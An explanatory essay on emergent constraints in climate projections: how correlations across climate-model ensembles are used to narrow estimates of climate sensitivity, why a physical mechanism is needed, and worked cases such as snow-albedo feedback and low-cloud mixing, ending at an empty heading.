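# Requiring a mechanism before trusting an emergent constraint, in climate projections and in language-model benchmarks

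## What an emergent constraint is and what counts as a mechanism for it

An emergent constraint narrows a climate projection using something that scientists can measure today. They take a few dozen climate models, look for a present-day quantity that correlates across the models with the projected one, and then measure that quantity in the real world. If the measured value is near the low end of the models' range, the projected value is probably near the corresponding end of its own range. This inference relies on a correlation among computer models, so climate scientists also ask for a mechanism, which is an explanation of why the two quantities are related. Researchers face much the same problem when they infer a hidden ability of language models from benchmark scores that correlate across many models.

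A climate model (or Earth system model) is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. It solves the equations of fluid motion and heat on a grid. Clouds and many other processes are too small for the grid, so modellers represent them with semi-empirical formulas called parametrizations. The same process usually has several defensible formulas, which is why different groups' models differ. A set of models that run the same experiments is called an ensemble. The main ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, an international effort, and are named after its successive generations, CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6.

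These models disagree a good deal about equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 1.5 to 6 °C across contemporary models. Much of this spread comes from feedbacks, the processes that amplify or damp warming, and especially from clouds. If a warmer world has less low cloud, it reflects less sunlight and warms further. Hurricane forecasters can weed out bad formulas by checking them against many storms, but climate scientists have only one planet and must predict its future warming before they can observe it.

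### How a measurement narrows a projection

Call the measurable quantity $X$, the predictor, and the projected quantity $Y$, the response. Each model supplies one pair of values. An emergent relationship is a pattern across the ensemble of the form

$$Y = f(X) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is some function, usually a straight line, and $\varepsilon$ is each model's small departure from it. The word "emergent" is there because no single model reveals $f$. One model is one dot on a chart, and it takes an ensemble to see a line.

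In this invented example with six models, $X$ is the percentage of a region's low cloud that disappears in an unusually warm year, and $Y$ is ECS in °C.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ (% of cloud lost) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| $Y$ (ECS, °C) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The best-fitting line is $Y = 1.5 + 0.5X$, and every model lies within 0.2 °C of it. Before any measurement, the models' values of $Y$ range from 2.1 to 4.4 °C. Suppose satellites show that the real region loses 3% of its cloud, give or take 0.5 percentage points. On the line, that range of $X$ corresponds to 2.75 to 3.25 °C. Allowing another 0.2 °C either way for the scatter puts $Y$ between about 2.55 and 3.45 °C. The emergent constraint is this narrowing of the range from 2.3 to 0.9 °C. If the satellite measurement were instead 3% give or take 2 percentage points, the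 same arithmetic would give 1.8 to 4.2 °C, and the measurement would be nearly worthless.

Published studies treat $X$ and $Y$ as probability distributions rather than simply adding up margins, but the logic and the weakness are the same. Williamson and colleagues mention a proposed constraint on the global cloud feedback that is of limited use because the uncertainty in the observed $X$ is large compared with the differences between models.

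*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example. Its $Y$ is the transient climate response, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, and its $X$ is the warming since 1975. The 31 CMIP6 models it uses have transient responses from 1.33 to 2.79 °C. With observations up to 2024, the constraint gives 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C, so the models that fall outside the range are those that warm the most.

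### Why a correlation is weak evidence

CMIP ensembles contain roughly 10 to 60 models, according to *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful* (Nowack and Watson-Parris, 2025), so a correlation across models rests on few data points. Each model also outputs a huge number of variables, so anyone who tries enough pairs will find some that correlate by chance.

Williamson and colleagues use a toy ensemble to show that a high correlation proves little if nobody knows how many others the investigator looked at first. Each "model" in the ensemble is a random number generator with 100 output variables, which gives 4,950 possible pairs with no real connection between them. With 30 such models, the standard formula gives an expected count of about two dozen pairs with a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction. With five models, the expected count is about 1,900. Williamson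 and colleagues note that real climate models are not random number generators.

An ensemble also contains fewer independent models than its size suggests, because modelling centres share components and many enter several versions of the same model. Boardman and colleagues' 31 models come from 21 listed centres, nine of which supplied two or three each. Two versions of CESM2 have transient responses of 2.06 and 1.98 °C, and counting them as independent would probably overstate the evidence. *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining* (Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues, 2014) describes an automated search for predictors of ECS in CMIP5. It warns that a large correlation is not sufficient proof of predictive skill and that dependence between models complicates significance tests.

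The correlation therefore needs outside support, and a mechanism is the obvious candidate. A mechanism for an emergent constraint is the chain of causes that makes differences between models in $X$ go together with differences in $Y$. $X$ itself hardly ever causes $Y$. In the invented example, the cloud that a region loses in one warm summer does not heat the planet a century later. If anything links the two, it is a common cause inside the models, such as a cloud formula that governs the response to both a warm summer and a warm century. Nowack and Watson-Parris point out that, because the link is indirect, a modeller can adjust a model until its $X$ matches observations and have no guarantee that its $Y$ has become more accurate.

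### Proposed and confirmed constraints

Most of the later discussion builds on the framework in *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change* (Hall, Cox and colleagues, 2019). By then the field had published nearly three dozen constraints, and Hall, Cox and colleagues thought people were sometimes using them to narrow projections before anyone had established that they were meaningful. They call a constraint "proposed" if it has a strong statistical relationship but no strong physical explanation, and "confirmed" once someone has documented that the relationship arises from a mechanism at work in the ensemble.

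Their example of a merely proposed constraint is a correlation between ECS and errors in how models place the Intertropical Convergence Zone, the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Many processes shape both quantities, and there was no obvious connection between them. Hall and colleagues think such findings should still be published, because publication gives others a reason to look for the link. They note that work on explaining this correlation had already begun.

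How does a constraint get from one class to the other? They offer three indicators, which differ a lot in how much they demand.

The least demanding standard is that the mechanism be plausible. Outside the tropics, clouds in CMIP5 models brighten as they warm, and the models in which this effect is strong in today's climate also show it strongly under climate change. The suggested reason is that warmth turns cloud ice into liquid. Droplets are typically smaller than ice particles and fall out as rain less efficiently, so the cloud becomes optically thicker and reflects more sunlight. When the constraint was first proposed, nobody had shown that this explained the relationship across models, but it fitted what cloud physicists had already observed. Plausibility is a matter of expert judgement, and in a system with so many interactions, an inventive scientist can find a plausible explanation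 for many correlations after the fact. Nowack and Watson-Parris argue that selecting the best-performing constraints will likely overfit even when each has a plausible mechanism.

To verify a mechanism, the investigator must go further and either use model output to show, link by link, how differences in $X$ between models lead to differences in $Y$, or derive the relationship from a reduced set of equations that keeps only the dominant terms. Researchers have done this for the snow-albedo feedback, in which melting snow uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Hall and colleagues expect verification to be easiest in cases like this, where $X$ and $Y$ are the same feedback on two time scales. It gets harder as more processes are involved. The frequency of El Niño is a difficult $X$ because it results from a complicated interaction, and ECS is a difficult $Y$ because it depends on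 the combined effect of several feedbacks.

Out-of-sample testing provides a different kind of evidence. It checks whether the relationship also appears in an ensemble that played no part in its discovery, such as the next CMIP generation or a perturbed-parameter ensemble, which consists of many versions of one model with different parameter values. Hall and colleagues describe this as involving "neither naming nor understanding of a mechanism". If the relationship reappears, it is less likely to be due to chance and probably has a systematic cause, but the test doesn't identify that cause. For example, Williamson and colleagues report that a relationship between ECS and the difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern midlatitudes has appeared in CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 but still lacks a physically plausible explanation.

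Passing a test on new models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because those models inherit code from older ones. Hall and colleagues say this makes true out-of-sample verification impossible, though they still count a relationship's survival as useful evidence. They treat failure as a strong sign that the constraint cannot be confirmed.

Hall and colleagues write that "probably no EC [emergent constraint] can ever be completely confirmed", and they speak of degrees of confirmation. Later work can also find a flaw in the evidence and return a constraint to the proposed class. Hall and colleagues judged that most constraints known at the time were still in that class.

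### A mechanism in the models and a mechanism in the world

The word "confirmed" is ambiguous. Hall and colleagues define it by a mechanism at work in the ensemble. Taken literally, that is a claim about computer programs, which explains why model E has both a higher $X$ and a higher $Y$ than model B. A prediction about the Earth needs a second claim, that the same process connects $X$ and $Y$ in the real climate in about the same proportion. Hall and colleagues know that the first claim can be true while the second is false, since they point out that the method cannot detect a bias that every model shares. Yet they also write that a confirmed constraint can be "confidently combined with observations", which more or less assumes the second claim.

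In the invented example, suppose all six models use the same cloud formula and differ only in one adjustable number. Raising that number makes a region lose more cloud in a warm summer and the planet warm more in the long run. An investigator could trace every step correctly and thoroughly verify that the mechanism is real in the models. But if real clouds also respond to a century of warming through a process that plays no part in a single warm summer, measuring $X$ tells us much less about the Earth's $Y$ than the line through the models suggests.

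Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, reproduced this problem with two ensembles of very simple climate models, each with 50 members. In one ensemble, the ocean is a single layer of water. The other adds a deep layer that exchanges heat with the surface. Both simulate 140 years of steadily increasing carbon dioxide, followed by 140 years at a constant level. Warming after 70 years is a strong predictor of warming after 280 years in the single-layer ensemble, but a much poorer one in the ensemble with a deep ocean.

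A single layer adjusts to a change in heating within a decade or two, so one parameter, the strength of the feedbacks, controls both early and late warming. A deep ocean takes centuries to adjust, so the remaining response cannot be predicted from the early warming alone. A scientist who had only the single-layer ensemble would find a strong correlation and could correctly trace it to the feedback parameter, but would then make a precise but wrong forecast for the real planet.

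A strong correlation across an ensemble of climate models does not necessarily count in a constraint's favour. Sanderson and colleagues argue that it may instead reflect a lack of variety in the ensemble, because strong relationships emerge more readily when the models differ in only a few ways. The correlation alone does not show whether the models have captured something simple about the climate or have all simplified it in the same way.

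The usual regression has this problem because it assumes that the real world is exchangeable with the models, meaning that the relationship is as likely to hold for the Earth as for one more member of the ensemble. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, call the assumptions of existing frameworks "indefensible". (This is Daniel Williamson, not the Mark Williamson who led the 2021 review.) They propose a Bayesian framework that adds explicit uncertainty for how reality might differ from the models, with the amount depending on how much confidence the physical argument deserves. That seems right, but somebody still has to decide how much confidence that is, and Sanderson and colleagues accept that such choices remain partly subjective.

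### What the relation between X and Y has to satisfy

Williamson and colleagues' 2021 review states more exactly what a usable constraint needs, with separate requirements for the models and the real world. The relation between $X$ and $Y$ in model $i$, written $f_i$, should be roughly the same in all the models, so that $f_i \approx f_j$ for any two of them. The relation should rest on a simplified theory that predicts its form and has clear assumptions, which others can test and falsify independently. The real world should obey the relation too. The review also calls for many independent models, a spread in $X$ that is large compared with the measurement error, and a real value of $X$ well inside the range of the models, so that nobody has to extrapolate the relation.

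Dozens of separately built climate models can share a relation partly because they solve many of the same equations, and because long-term averages often depend on far fewer variables than a model's full state, which runs to tens of millions of numbers for the atmosphere alone. The review compares this to a gas, whose pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law although its molecules number in the trillions. If a relation comes from well-tested physics that the models share, such as the laws of fluid motion, it has a good chance of holding in the real world, because the Earth obeys the same physics. But models also share parametrizations, such as a popular cloud formula, that the Earth does not necessarily follow, and a relation that comes from one of these may hold only among the models.

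An emergent constraint needs a falsifiable theory because a regression line alone only summarizes the models. A theory about how the planet's heat loss changes with its temperature, for example, also applies to the Earth, and scientists can check its assumptions against observations without using the ensemble. Boardman and colleagues' constraint has a theory of this kind, since simple models with one or two boxes for the climate's heat predict a straight line between past warming and the transient response. More generally, *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science* (2026) uses linear response theory, the mathematics of how a system reacts to a small push, to look for conditions that must hold for one class of these relationships to exist.

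The condition on the real world is the hardest to establish, because no one can observe the Earth's $Y$ in time for it to be useful, so the evidence has to come from the process itself. If the proposed mechanism is that warming turns cloud ice into droplets, scientists can study real clouds to see whether this happens and how strongly. Such observations provide direct evidence about the Earth, which an analysis of model output cannot. But they cover only today's clouds, and extending them to a much warmer planet depends on the theory.

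## Writing the mechanism down so that it can be tested

A mechanism usually starts as a sentence or two of physical reasoning, such as "models with more mixing lose more cloud as they warm". To make it testable, an investigator breaks it into a chain of links, each connecting two quantities available in model output. For each link, the investigator writes down the expected sign (whether the second quantity rises or falls when the first rises) and, if the physics allows, the expected size. This should happen before anyone looks at the data, because it is easy to find a reason for either sign once the answer is known.

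Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017) tried this on 19 published constraints in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*. They asked what each proposed explanation implied about the sign and rough strength of the correlation with ECS. These weren't strictly predictions, because other groups had already published most of the correlations, but the exercise showed that six of the 19 constraints had no testable explanation.

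The expected size of a correlation matters as well as its sign. One old proposal is that models with a larger temperature swing between January and July should also warm more from carbon dioxide, since both are responses to a change in heating. Caldwell and colleagues expected this correlation to be positive but fairly weak, because many things affect surface temperature and some, such as ocean circulation, are too slow to show up within a season. They found −0.36 in 12 CMIP3 models and +0.35 in 27 CMIP5 models. They point out that small samples can easily miss a weak relationship, so these conflicting results do not necessarily refute the proposal. A mechanism that predicts only a weak correlation is hard to support or refute with a few dozen models.

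### Snow-albedo feedback

The clearest example of a well-specified mechanism is also the earliest documented emergent constraint. Melting snow lowers the land's albedo, the fraction of sunlight that it reflects, and the extra sunlight absorbed causes more warming. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, measured the strength of this feedback in 17 models as the extra sunlight absorbed per degree of warming:

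$$\left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial T_s}\right)_{\text{snow}} = -I \times \frac{\partial \alpha_p}{\partial \alpha_s} \times \frac{\Delta \alpha_s}{\Delta T_s}$$

Here $Q$ is the absorbed sunlight, $T_s$ is the surface air temperature, and $I$ is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere. The surface albedo is $\alpha_s$, and $\alpha_p$ is the albedo of the planet as seen from space, which changes less because the atmosphere partly masks the surface. Suppose $I$ is 400 watts per square metre, $\alpha_p$ changes by half as much as $\alpha_s$, and $\alpha_s$ falls by 0.01 per degree. The feedback is then 400 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 2 watts per square metre per degree over the region. The albedo figure is realistic, since *Snow albedo feedback* (Thackeray and Fletcher, 2016) gives a peak of around 1% per degree in spring from observation-based estimates.

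Splitting the feedback into factors shows where the models disagree. Most of them agree to within 10% that a change in surface albedo changes planetary albedo by half as much. Hall and Qu attribute this agreement to the fact that this factor depends mainly on the cloudless part of the atmosphere, which the models treat in much the same way. The last factor, $\Delta \alpha_s / \Delta T_s$, varies threefold between models, so Hall and Qu tried to constrain that one.

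They calculated it twice for each model, over land north of 30°N. For $X$, they divided the change in albedo from April to May by the change in temperature over the same period. For $Y$, they did the same with the changes from April in the twentieth century to April in the twenty-second. Dividing by the temperature change is important because a model shouldn't count as having a strong snow feedback if it only gets hot for other reasons. Thackeray (2017), in *Using a hierarchy of climate models to investigate snow processes*, found that much of the spread in future snow cover comes from differences in how much the models warm.

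The mechanism predicts that $X$ and $Y$ should be roughly equal if a degree of warming has the same effect on the snow whether it arrives in a month or over two centuries. The regression line should then have a slope near one and pass close to the origin. Hall and Qu found a slope of nearly one, with $r^2 = 0.92$. In 25 CMIP5 models the slope was 1.11 and the intercept was close to zero, and neither differed significantly from the expected value. If snow took decades to adjust to warming, $X$ and $Y$ could still correlate, but there would be no reason to expect them to be equal. Hall and Qu conclude that the snowpack in every model responds fast enough for its response to spring warming to resemble its response to a century of warming.

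Satellites can measure the real $X$ because spring comes every year. When Hall and Qu compared the models with nearly 20 years of data, three were very close to the observed range, while the feedback was too weak in eleven and too strong in three. The satellite albedos could have been wrong, since they came from a single visible wavelength. But for the models with the weakest feedback to be right, the satellites would have had to overstate the April-to-May drop in albedo by a factor of two.

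### Why the models' snow differs

A line with a slope of one doesn't explain why one model lies at the bottom of it and another at the top. Hall and Qu had a preliminary clue, which was that the feedback was stronger in models that assigned a higher albedo to deep snow. Later work confirmed the idea and identified the parts of the models responsible. To a first approximation,

$$\frac{\Delta \alpha_s}{\Delta T_s} \approx (\alpha_{\text{snow}} - \alpha_{\text{bare}}) \times \frac{\Delta(\text{snow cover})}{\Delta T_s},$$

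so the feedback depends on the contrast between snow-covered and snow-free land. Among the 25 CMIP5 models, the albedo of snow-covered land ranges from 0.39 to 0.75. If bare ground has an albedo of 0.2 in all of them (an invented round number), the contrast ranges from 0.19 to 0.55. That alone would make the feedback nearly three times as strong in one model as in another, even if both lost snow at the same rate.

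Much of this range comes from how models represent forests. Fresh, deep snow is very bright, but a dense forest stays dark even with snow on the ground and in the branches, and models differ widely in how they represent this masking. *Investigating the spread of surface albedo in snow covered forests* finds that some CMIP5 models are too bright over the northern forests in winter because they have the wrong types of plants or the wrong amount of foliage. Essery (2013), in *Large-scale simulations of snow albedo masking by forests*, fed observed snow and vegetation into three common methods, and all three gave similar and fairly realistic albedos, so the formulas may not be the main problem. He suspects that some climate models use unrealistic parameter values. Thackeray, Qu and Hall (2018), in *Why Do Models Produce Spread in Snow Albedo Feedback?*, attribute most of the spread to differences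 in how models represent the snowpack, vegetation and albedo.

This supplies the common cause a mechanism needs. A model with poorly masked snow has a large contrast, which enters both $X$ and $Y$. Hall and colleagues count this as a verified mechanism. *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6* (Thackeray, Hall and colleagues, 2021) found the relationship equally strong in the next generation of models.

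It is still mostly a finding about models. The approximation above omits the darkening of snow as it warms, before it disappears. *Using models and satellite observations to evaluate the strength of snow albedo feedback* (Fletcher, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites a breakdown in which the contrast between snow-covered and snow-free ground accounts for 80% of the simulated feedback and this darkening for 20%, though it contrasts that breakdown with other work. A model could therefore match the observed total with the wrong mixture of the two. The seasonal cycle also can't reveal slow changes, such as forest spreading onto open tundra over a century and masking snow that is now exposed. Neither problem seems likely to overturn the constraint, but a good fit among models doesn't settle them, because both concern the Earth.

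### Shallow mixing and low cloud

Low cloud is a harder case because the quantity measured today is not the feedback itself. Sherwood, Bony and Dufresne (2014), in *Spread in model climate sensitivity traced to atmospheric convective mixing*, start from the boundary layer, the lowest kilometre or two of the atmosphere, where low clouds form over the ocean. Some of the air leaving this layer rises high into the atmosphere, rains out most of its water and comes back down dry. Other air rises only a few kilometres and keeps most of its vapour. This shallow mixing dries the boundary layer, and they propose that the drying strengthens as the climate warms, which thins the low cloud.

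Sherwood and colleagues measure the mixing with two indices. $S$ covers mixing by small-scale convection, which models parametrize. It uses the differences in temperature and humidity between heights of about 1.5 and 3 km over the warm western Pacific and nearby ocean, since shallow mixing should leave the upper air relatively cool and moist. $D$ covers mixing by circulations large enough for the model's grid to resolve, and is the ratio of shallow to deep overturning over part of the tropical ocean. The two indices are uncorrelated across models, which suggests that different aspects of model design control them. Because they vary over similar ranges, and the drying associated with each responds to warming by roughly similar amounts, the overall index is their sum.

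| Link | Expected sign and size | Support |
|---|---|---|
| More shallow mixing gives a higher $S$ or $D$ | Positive | For $S$, temperature and humidity vary together across 48 models, as mixing would imply |
| Warming strengthens the drying, most of all where mixing was already strong | Positive; 5–7% per °C, against about 2% for evaporation | Output from about ten models; correlation with the initial index about 0.8 for $S$ and 0.5 for $D$ |
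| Stronger drying reduces low cloud | Negative; drying must differ between models by about 3 W/m² per °C to explain the spread in cloud feedback | Size taken from two earlier modelling studies |
| Less low cloud raises ECS | Positive | The combined index explains about half the variance in ECS across 43 models |

The size of the effect supports this mechanism. When Sherwood and colleagues warmed the ocean by 4 °C in the models with suitable output, the drying by parametrized convection increased by 4 to 17 watts per square metre, depending on the model. The spread is about 3 watts per square metre per degree, roughly what the chain requires. With a spread ten times smaller, the mechanism could have been real but far too weak to matter.

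The rate of 5–7% per degree, however, assumes that the mixing rate stays the same as the climate warms. Warmer air holds about 7% more water vapour per degree, so the same amount of mixing carries about 7% more moisture out of the boundary layer. If shallow mixing removes 20 units of moisture in one model and 40 in another, then after one degree of warming it removes 21.4 and 42.8, so the extra drying is twice as large in the model with twice the mixing. If the mixing rate instead fell by 5% per degree, the moisture removed would grow by only about 2% per degree, no faster than evaporation, and the argument for a loss of cloud would no longer hold.

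Caldwell and colleagues say that a constant mixing rate "remains to be proven". Sherwood and colleagues have evidence for it in the large-scale part of the mixing, where moisture transport grew at about the rate expected from unchanged circulations, but they write that more work is needed to understand why. The small-scale evidence is less direct because the available output combines shallow mixing with all other parametrized convection. The drying effect of this combined convection grew by 6% to 30% for 4 °C of warming, and in the models with the lowest $S$ it did not outpace evaporation.

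The argument also has to link two kinds of region, because the indices come from where air rises, while much of the disagreement about low cloud comes from where it sinks. Sherwood and colleagues suggest that models with more small-scale mixing in one kind of region also have more in the other, but acknowledge that they couldn't confirm this directly. Their constraint implied a climate sensitivity of about 4 °C and a lower limit of about 3 °C, and both figures depend on these two links.

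### Getting from low cloud to climate sensitivity

Qu and co-authors proposed a low-cloud constraint in 2013 that looks more like the snow example. They studied the sheets of low cloud over the cooler subtropical oceans, and used the response of cloud to temperature from year to year to predict its response to long-term warming. Caldwell and colleagues write the change in low cloud cover, $L$, as

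$$\Delta L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial T}\,\Delta T + \frac{\partial L}{\partial E}\,\Delta E,$$

where $T$ is the sea surface temperature and $E$ is the strength of the inversion, the layer of warm air that caps the cloud. Both slopes come from year-to-year variations in the present climate. Qu and co-authors found the inversion term less important. Dropping it and dividing by $\Delta T$ leaves $\Delta L/\Delta T \approx \partial L/\partial T$, with the future response on the left and something measurable on the right.

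So far $Y$ is only a change in cloud cover, and Qu and co-authors had not tested their constraint on ECS. To do that, Caldwell and colleagues had to use warming in these regions as a proxy for global warming, cloud cover as a proxy for the cloud feedback, and the cloud feedback as a proxy for ECS. They call each of these proxies imperfect, but the correlation should still clearly be negative, because a model whose cloud cover increases with warming reflects more sunlight and should have a lower ECS.

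Correlation weakens quickly along a chain of imperfect links. Suppose the year-to-year cloud response correlates at 0.8 with the long-term one, which correlates at 0.8 with the cloud feedback, which correlates at 0.8 with ECS. If the scatter at each step is unrelated to the scatter at the others, the correlation from one end to the other, ignoring signs, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which explains only about a quarter of the variance in ECS. A weak correlation is therefore compatible with a sound mechanism. A correlation of 0.9 would be suspicious, because this chain alone couldn't produce it.

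The physical reason to expect the same response on both time scales comes from Bretherton and Blossey, whose simulations were fine enough to resolve the larger eddies in the cloud layer. In their account, warmth increases the upward flow of moisture within that layer, which makes the cloud draw in more dry air from above and shrink. Caldwell and colleagues note that this happens much faster than the year-to-year variations that Qu and co-authors used, so short- and long-term responses should match wherever this process dominates. But climate models are far too coarse to simulate these eddies, and in 2017 nobody had shown that the same process explained the models' behaviour.

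### Constraints that predict nothing in advance

Some proposed constraints lack a mechanism clear enough to predict even the sign of the correlation. Fasullo and Trenberth (2012) correlated present-day humidity with ECS across CMIP3 models at each latitude and height, and picked the two regions with the largest correlations, one in the dry air of the southern subtropics and the other in the moist air near the equator. Caldwell and colleagues could find no clear mechanism for either, so they could not say in advance whether the correlations should be positive or negative. Picking the largest correlations would have produced two "predictors" from almost any map, so it is not very surprising that both were very weak in CMIP5.

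A single missing link can cause the same difficulty. Su and co-authors found in 2014 that models with a more realistic Hadley circulation, the large overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics, tended to have ECS in a particular range. A change in this circulation would plausibly change clouds. But it is unclear how a model's skill at simulating the circulation today relates to how the circulation will change in the future, so Caldwell and colleagues again could not derive a sign.

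Tian's 2015 constraint, the correlation between ECS and misplaced tropical rain mentioned earlier, is trickier because existing findings can be combined to predict its sign. Its $X$ is the average rainfall over a box in the southeast Pacific where many models produce too much rain. Caldwell and colleagues note that other researchers had linked this error to a shortage of cloud over the Southern Ocean, and that such a shortage might leave room for cloud to increase with warming, which would lower ECS. Together these links imply a negative correlation. But the link with rainfall appeared only in models with fixed sea surface temperatures, and the link between Southern Ocean cloud and ECS had its own problems. A sign predicted by combining whatever findings point the right way is no more reliable than those findings.

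An incomplete explanation can still turn out to be right, as with the extratropical clouds that brighten as they warm. The proposed cause, a change from ice to liquid droplets, was only plausible at first, but it suggests a further test. Models differ in the temperature at which their clouds freeze. A model that freezes cloud at higher temperatures has more ice to turn into liquid, so its clouds should brighten more. Caldwell and colleagues cite work by McCoy and co-authors, which found that models whose clouds freeze at higher temperatures do tend to have a more negative cloud feedback. Hall and colleagues also report that later research showed the mechanism at work in the models.

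### Choosing what to predict

These examples differ partly in how much the investigator asks $Y$ to include. The snow constraint predicts one feedback, whereas most of the others try to predict ECS, which depends on all of them:

$$\text{ECS} = -\frac{F}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \lambda_{\text{snow and ice}} + \lambda_{\text{cloud}} + \lambda_{\text{water vapour}} + \dots$$

$F$ is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide and $\lambda$ is the net feedback, which is negative in a stable climate. Caldwell and colleagues find it hard to believe that one physical mechanism could explain most of the spread in a quantity this complex. They think a single feedback may be the better target, because its causal chain is shorter and gives unrelated processes fewer places to interfere.

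However, constraining the snow-albedo feedback may not matter much for global warming. Thackeray and Fletcher put the feedback at about 0.1 watts per square metre per degree globally, roughly 7% of the water vapour feedback. Across the 25 CMIP5 models it ranges from 0.03 to 0.16, with an average of 0.08. A model with this average value, $F = 4$ and $\lambda = -1.2$ has an ECS of 3.3 °C. Moving only the snow feedback from one end of its range to the other changes the ECS from 3.2 to 3.6 °C, so even a perfect measurement of it would remove very little of the disagreement about ECS. The measurement would be much more useful for projecting the climate of Canada or Siberia, because the feedback may account for nearly half the simulated warming in parts of the northern continents, as Hall and Qu note.

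Cloud feedback is a better compromise for studying ECS. Sherwood and colleagues give a range from roughly zero to 1.2–1.4 watts per square metre per degree across models, about ten times as wide as the range for snow. Caldwell and colleagues tested two constraints on high-latitude cloud and dropped them because they correlated poorly with ECS. They took this to mean that only constraints on tropical cloud strongly affect ECS. The response of tropical low cloud is therefore specific enough for its mechanism to be traced, and its effect on ECS is large enough to justify the work.

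Hall and colleagues give another reason to work with feedbacks. Two predictors may each correlate with ECS because they are tied to different feedbacks, and they may then imply different values of ECS for the real climate. Averaging them would make little sense. Hall and colleagues recommend treating the conflict as a sign that neither constraint is confirmed, and reformulating each one to predict the feedback it depends on.

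## Deriving the expected relationship from a simple model

Most of the mechanisms described so far predict the sign of a correlation and perhaps its rough size. Sometimes investigators can also write an equation for a much simplified climate and solve it to find how $Y$ should depend on $X$. The solution gives the shape and slope of the relationship before they plot the models, so they can test it against the ensemble. In their 2021 review, Williamson and colleagues derive such relationships for the large family of constraints that predict a long-term response from a seasonal cycle, a trend or year-to-year variability.

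### The response of a linear system

Let $V$ be the departure of some quantity from its normal value, such as the carbon stored in a forest or the temperature of the planet, and let $z$ be the departure of whatever drives it. If both are small, then to a good approximation

$$\frac{dV}{dt} + \frac{V}{\tau} = \mu z.$$

Here $\mu$ measures how fast $V$ starts to change when the driver changes, and $\tau$ is the system's recovery time, which is how long $V$ takes to shrink to about 37% of its size once the driver returns to normal.

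If the driver changes permanently, $V$ eventually settles at a new level. At that point $dV/dt$ is zero and $V = \tau\mu z$, so the equilibrium sensitivity, meaning the eventual change in $V$ per unit change in $z$, is

$$\xi = \tau\mu.$$

Suppose a degree of warming makes a forest lose carbon at an initial rate of 2 tonnes per hectare per year, and the forest's recovery time is 20 years. The eventual loss is then 2 × 20 = 40 tonnes per hectare. A few years of measurements might reveal the initial rate, but forecasting the eventual loss also requires knowing the recovery time.

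Under a seasonal cycle, the driver is a wave with amplitude $a_z$ and angular frequency $\omega$, which is $2\pi$ per year. Writing it as $z = a_z e^{i\omega t}$ and looking for a solution of the same frequency, $V = A e^{i\omega t}$, turns the equation into $(i\omega + 1/\tau)A = \mu a_z$. The amplitude of $V$ is the absolute value of $A$:

$$a_v = \frac{\mu\tau\, a_z}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2\tau^2}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \xi = \frac{a_v}{a_z}\sqrt{1+\omega^2\tau^2}.$$

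Scientists can measure the ratio $a_v/a_z$ every year, and multiplying it by the square root gives the eventual response. With a recovery time of 0.1 year, or about five weeks, $\omega\tau$ is 0.63 and the square root is about 1.2. With a recovery time of 5 years, $\omega\tau$ and the square root are both about 31.

A fast system adjusts almost completely within a season, so its seasonal response is close to its full response. Snow cover behaves this way, which is why the snow-albedo constraint has a slope near one. A slow system has barely begun to respond when the season changes, so we can infer $\mu$ from its seasonal cycle but learn almost nothing about $\tau$.

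For a constraint, the size of the factor matters less than how much it differs between models. If $\tau$ is 0.05 year in one model and 0.1 in another, their factors differ by only 13%, which would move the models very little from a straight line. If $\tau$ is 5 years in one and 10 in the other, two models with identical seasonal cycles have eventual responses that differ by a factor of two. A constraint on a slow process therefore needs a value of $\tau$ for each model and for the real world. The delay between the peak of the driver and the peak of $V$ is little help in estimating $\tau$, because it approaches a quarter of a year in every slow system and changes by less than a day as $\tau$ goes from 5 to 10 years.

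The exception is a slow process whose recovery time happens to be similar in all the models. Cox (2019), in *Emergent Constraints on Climate-Carbon Cycle Feedbacks*, describes a constraint on the carbon that tropical land loses as it warms. Its $X$ is the extra growth of atmospheric carbon dioxide in warm years, which is a flow of carbon, and its $Y$ is the long-term change in the amount stored. The constraint narrowed the estimated loss from a range of 29 to 133 billion tonnes per degree to 53 ± 17. The 2021 review uses this case to illustrate how similar recovery times can give a simple relationship between a flow and a store, but it says that in general $\tau$ needs a separate estimate supported by its own theory.

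Recovery times also matter for constraints based on trends. Suppose the driver grows steadily for 50 years and then stops growing. The review's formula implies that the total change in a system with a recovery time of 4 years will eventually reach about 1.09 times the change at year 50. With a recovery time of 200 years, it will reach 8.7 times that change.

### Estimating sensitivity from random fluctuations

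The driver can also be random. Weather constantly adds a little heat to the planet or takes some away, and a simple model can represent this as white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem, from statistical physics, relates how a system fluctuates under such noise to how it responds to a small steady push. As Cox explains it, a more sensitive system damps its fluctuations less effectively, so they are larger and last longer. For example, a weight on a soft spring in thick oil moves further under a steady push than a weight on a stiff spring. Under random jostling, it also wanders further and takes longer to come back.

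Einstein used this kind of reasoning in his work on Brownian motion, and Leith proposed applying it to the climate in 1975. The theorem holds strictly only for linear systems close to equilibrium, so it is an approximation for the climate. In principle, scientists could use it to calculate the Earth's sensitivity from observations alone, but they would need a much longer record of the climate's natural fluctuations than they have. An emergent constraint needs less observational data because the models supply the relationship between fluctuations and sensitivity.

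### From temperature variability to ECS

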